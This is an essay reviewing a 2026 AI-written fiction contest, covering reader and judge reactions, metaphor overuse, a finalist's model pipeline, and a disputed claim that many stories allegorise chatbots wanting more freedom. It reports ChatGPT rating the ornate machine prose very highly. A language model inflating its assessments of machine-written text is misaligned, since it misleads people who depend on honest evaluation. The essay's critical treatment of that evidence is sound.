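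Horst thought the problem with AI stories was that their parts are interchangeable. The example is a line from the story Sam Altman published in 2025, in which the AI narrator calls itself "a democracy of ghosts". ChatGPT readily supplied alternatives, such as "a republic of voices", and Horst thought any of them would have left the story intact. Plenty of lines in human fiction would fail this test too, but interchangeability is still a fault that a judge of single sentences would miss, since each version sounds good by itself.

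The *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* contains stories by six finalists. The winner, "The June", is about a man who can turn his experiences into food. The worse the experience, the better the dish, so he leaves his wife in order to cook the best one. The narrator says early on, "That night I lay down in the dark and ate the day."

In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a literary blogger's first impression was that the results were neither slop nor especially good, but the blogger added that the same was true of much human fiction. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who co-wrote an account of the contest, thought the best entries were worth reading and might be worth rereading after careful editing.

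Other readers were harsher. One on The Motte objected to a passage that used three metaphors in a row for something tasteless, including "The underside of a clean plate". In Hacker News' *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a commenter contrasted the entries with recent stories in magazines such as *Clarkesworld* and *Granta*, which used few metaphors and more specific language. These readers knew that a machine had written the stories, which tends to lower people's ratings, but anyone can verify the overuse of metaphor by counting.

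ChatGPT, by contrast, rated the work very highly, according to The Common Reader. This fits the pattern of language models overrating ornate machine prose, but it was a single informal query to a chatbot that tends to give high ratings. The result would be stronger evidence if someone had also asked the same model about the *Clarkesworld* stories.

The most useful evidence about method comes from a finalist who posts on The Motte as self_made_human. The finalist built a system of cooperating model calls and revised it over dozens of cycles, reading hundreds of thousands of tokens of output. The finalist thought that giving the model a large collection of the finalist's own writing to refer to made "all the difference". This is again imitation, here of the person running the system. The rules banned human editing, but the finalist's taste still shaped every revision, so the finalist was doing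 the job of a reward model. One of the resulting stories made the finalist sob, but another forum user couldn't work out its plot.

Gwern noticed that many of the stories, which ranged from urban horror to fairy tales and martial-arts comedy, could be read as allegories of a chatbot's situation, often with the moral that chatbots deserve more freedom. In "The Tallyman", a supernatural debt collector speaks like a polite clerk and seems to regret the debt it has come for, but its rules forbid mercy. Most of the judges hadn't noticed the pattern while reading.

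This reading is open to doubt. A commenter on Hacker News found no such moral in "The Tallyman" and suggested that Senator McCarthy could have found communism in the same stories. Debt collectors bound by rules were also common in folklore long before chatbots. Nobody seems to have mixed these stories with human ones and asked readers who didn't know the theory to look for the allegory. If Gwern is right, though, even careful human judges who read the stories one at a time thought they were varied, when many shared the same allegory.
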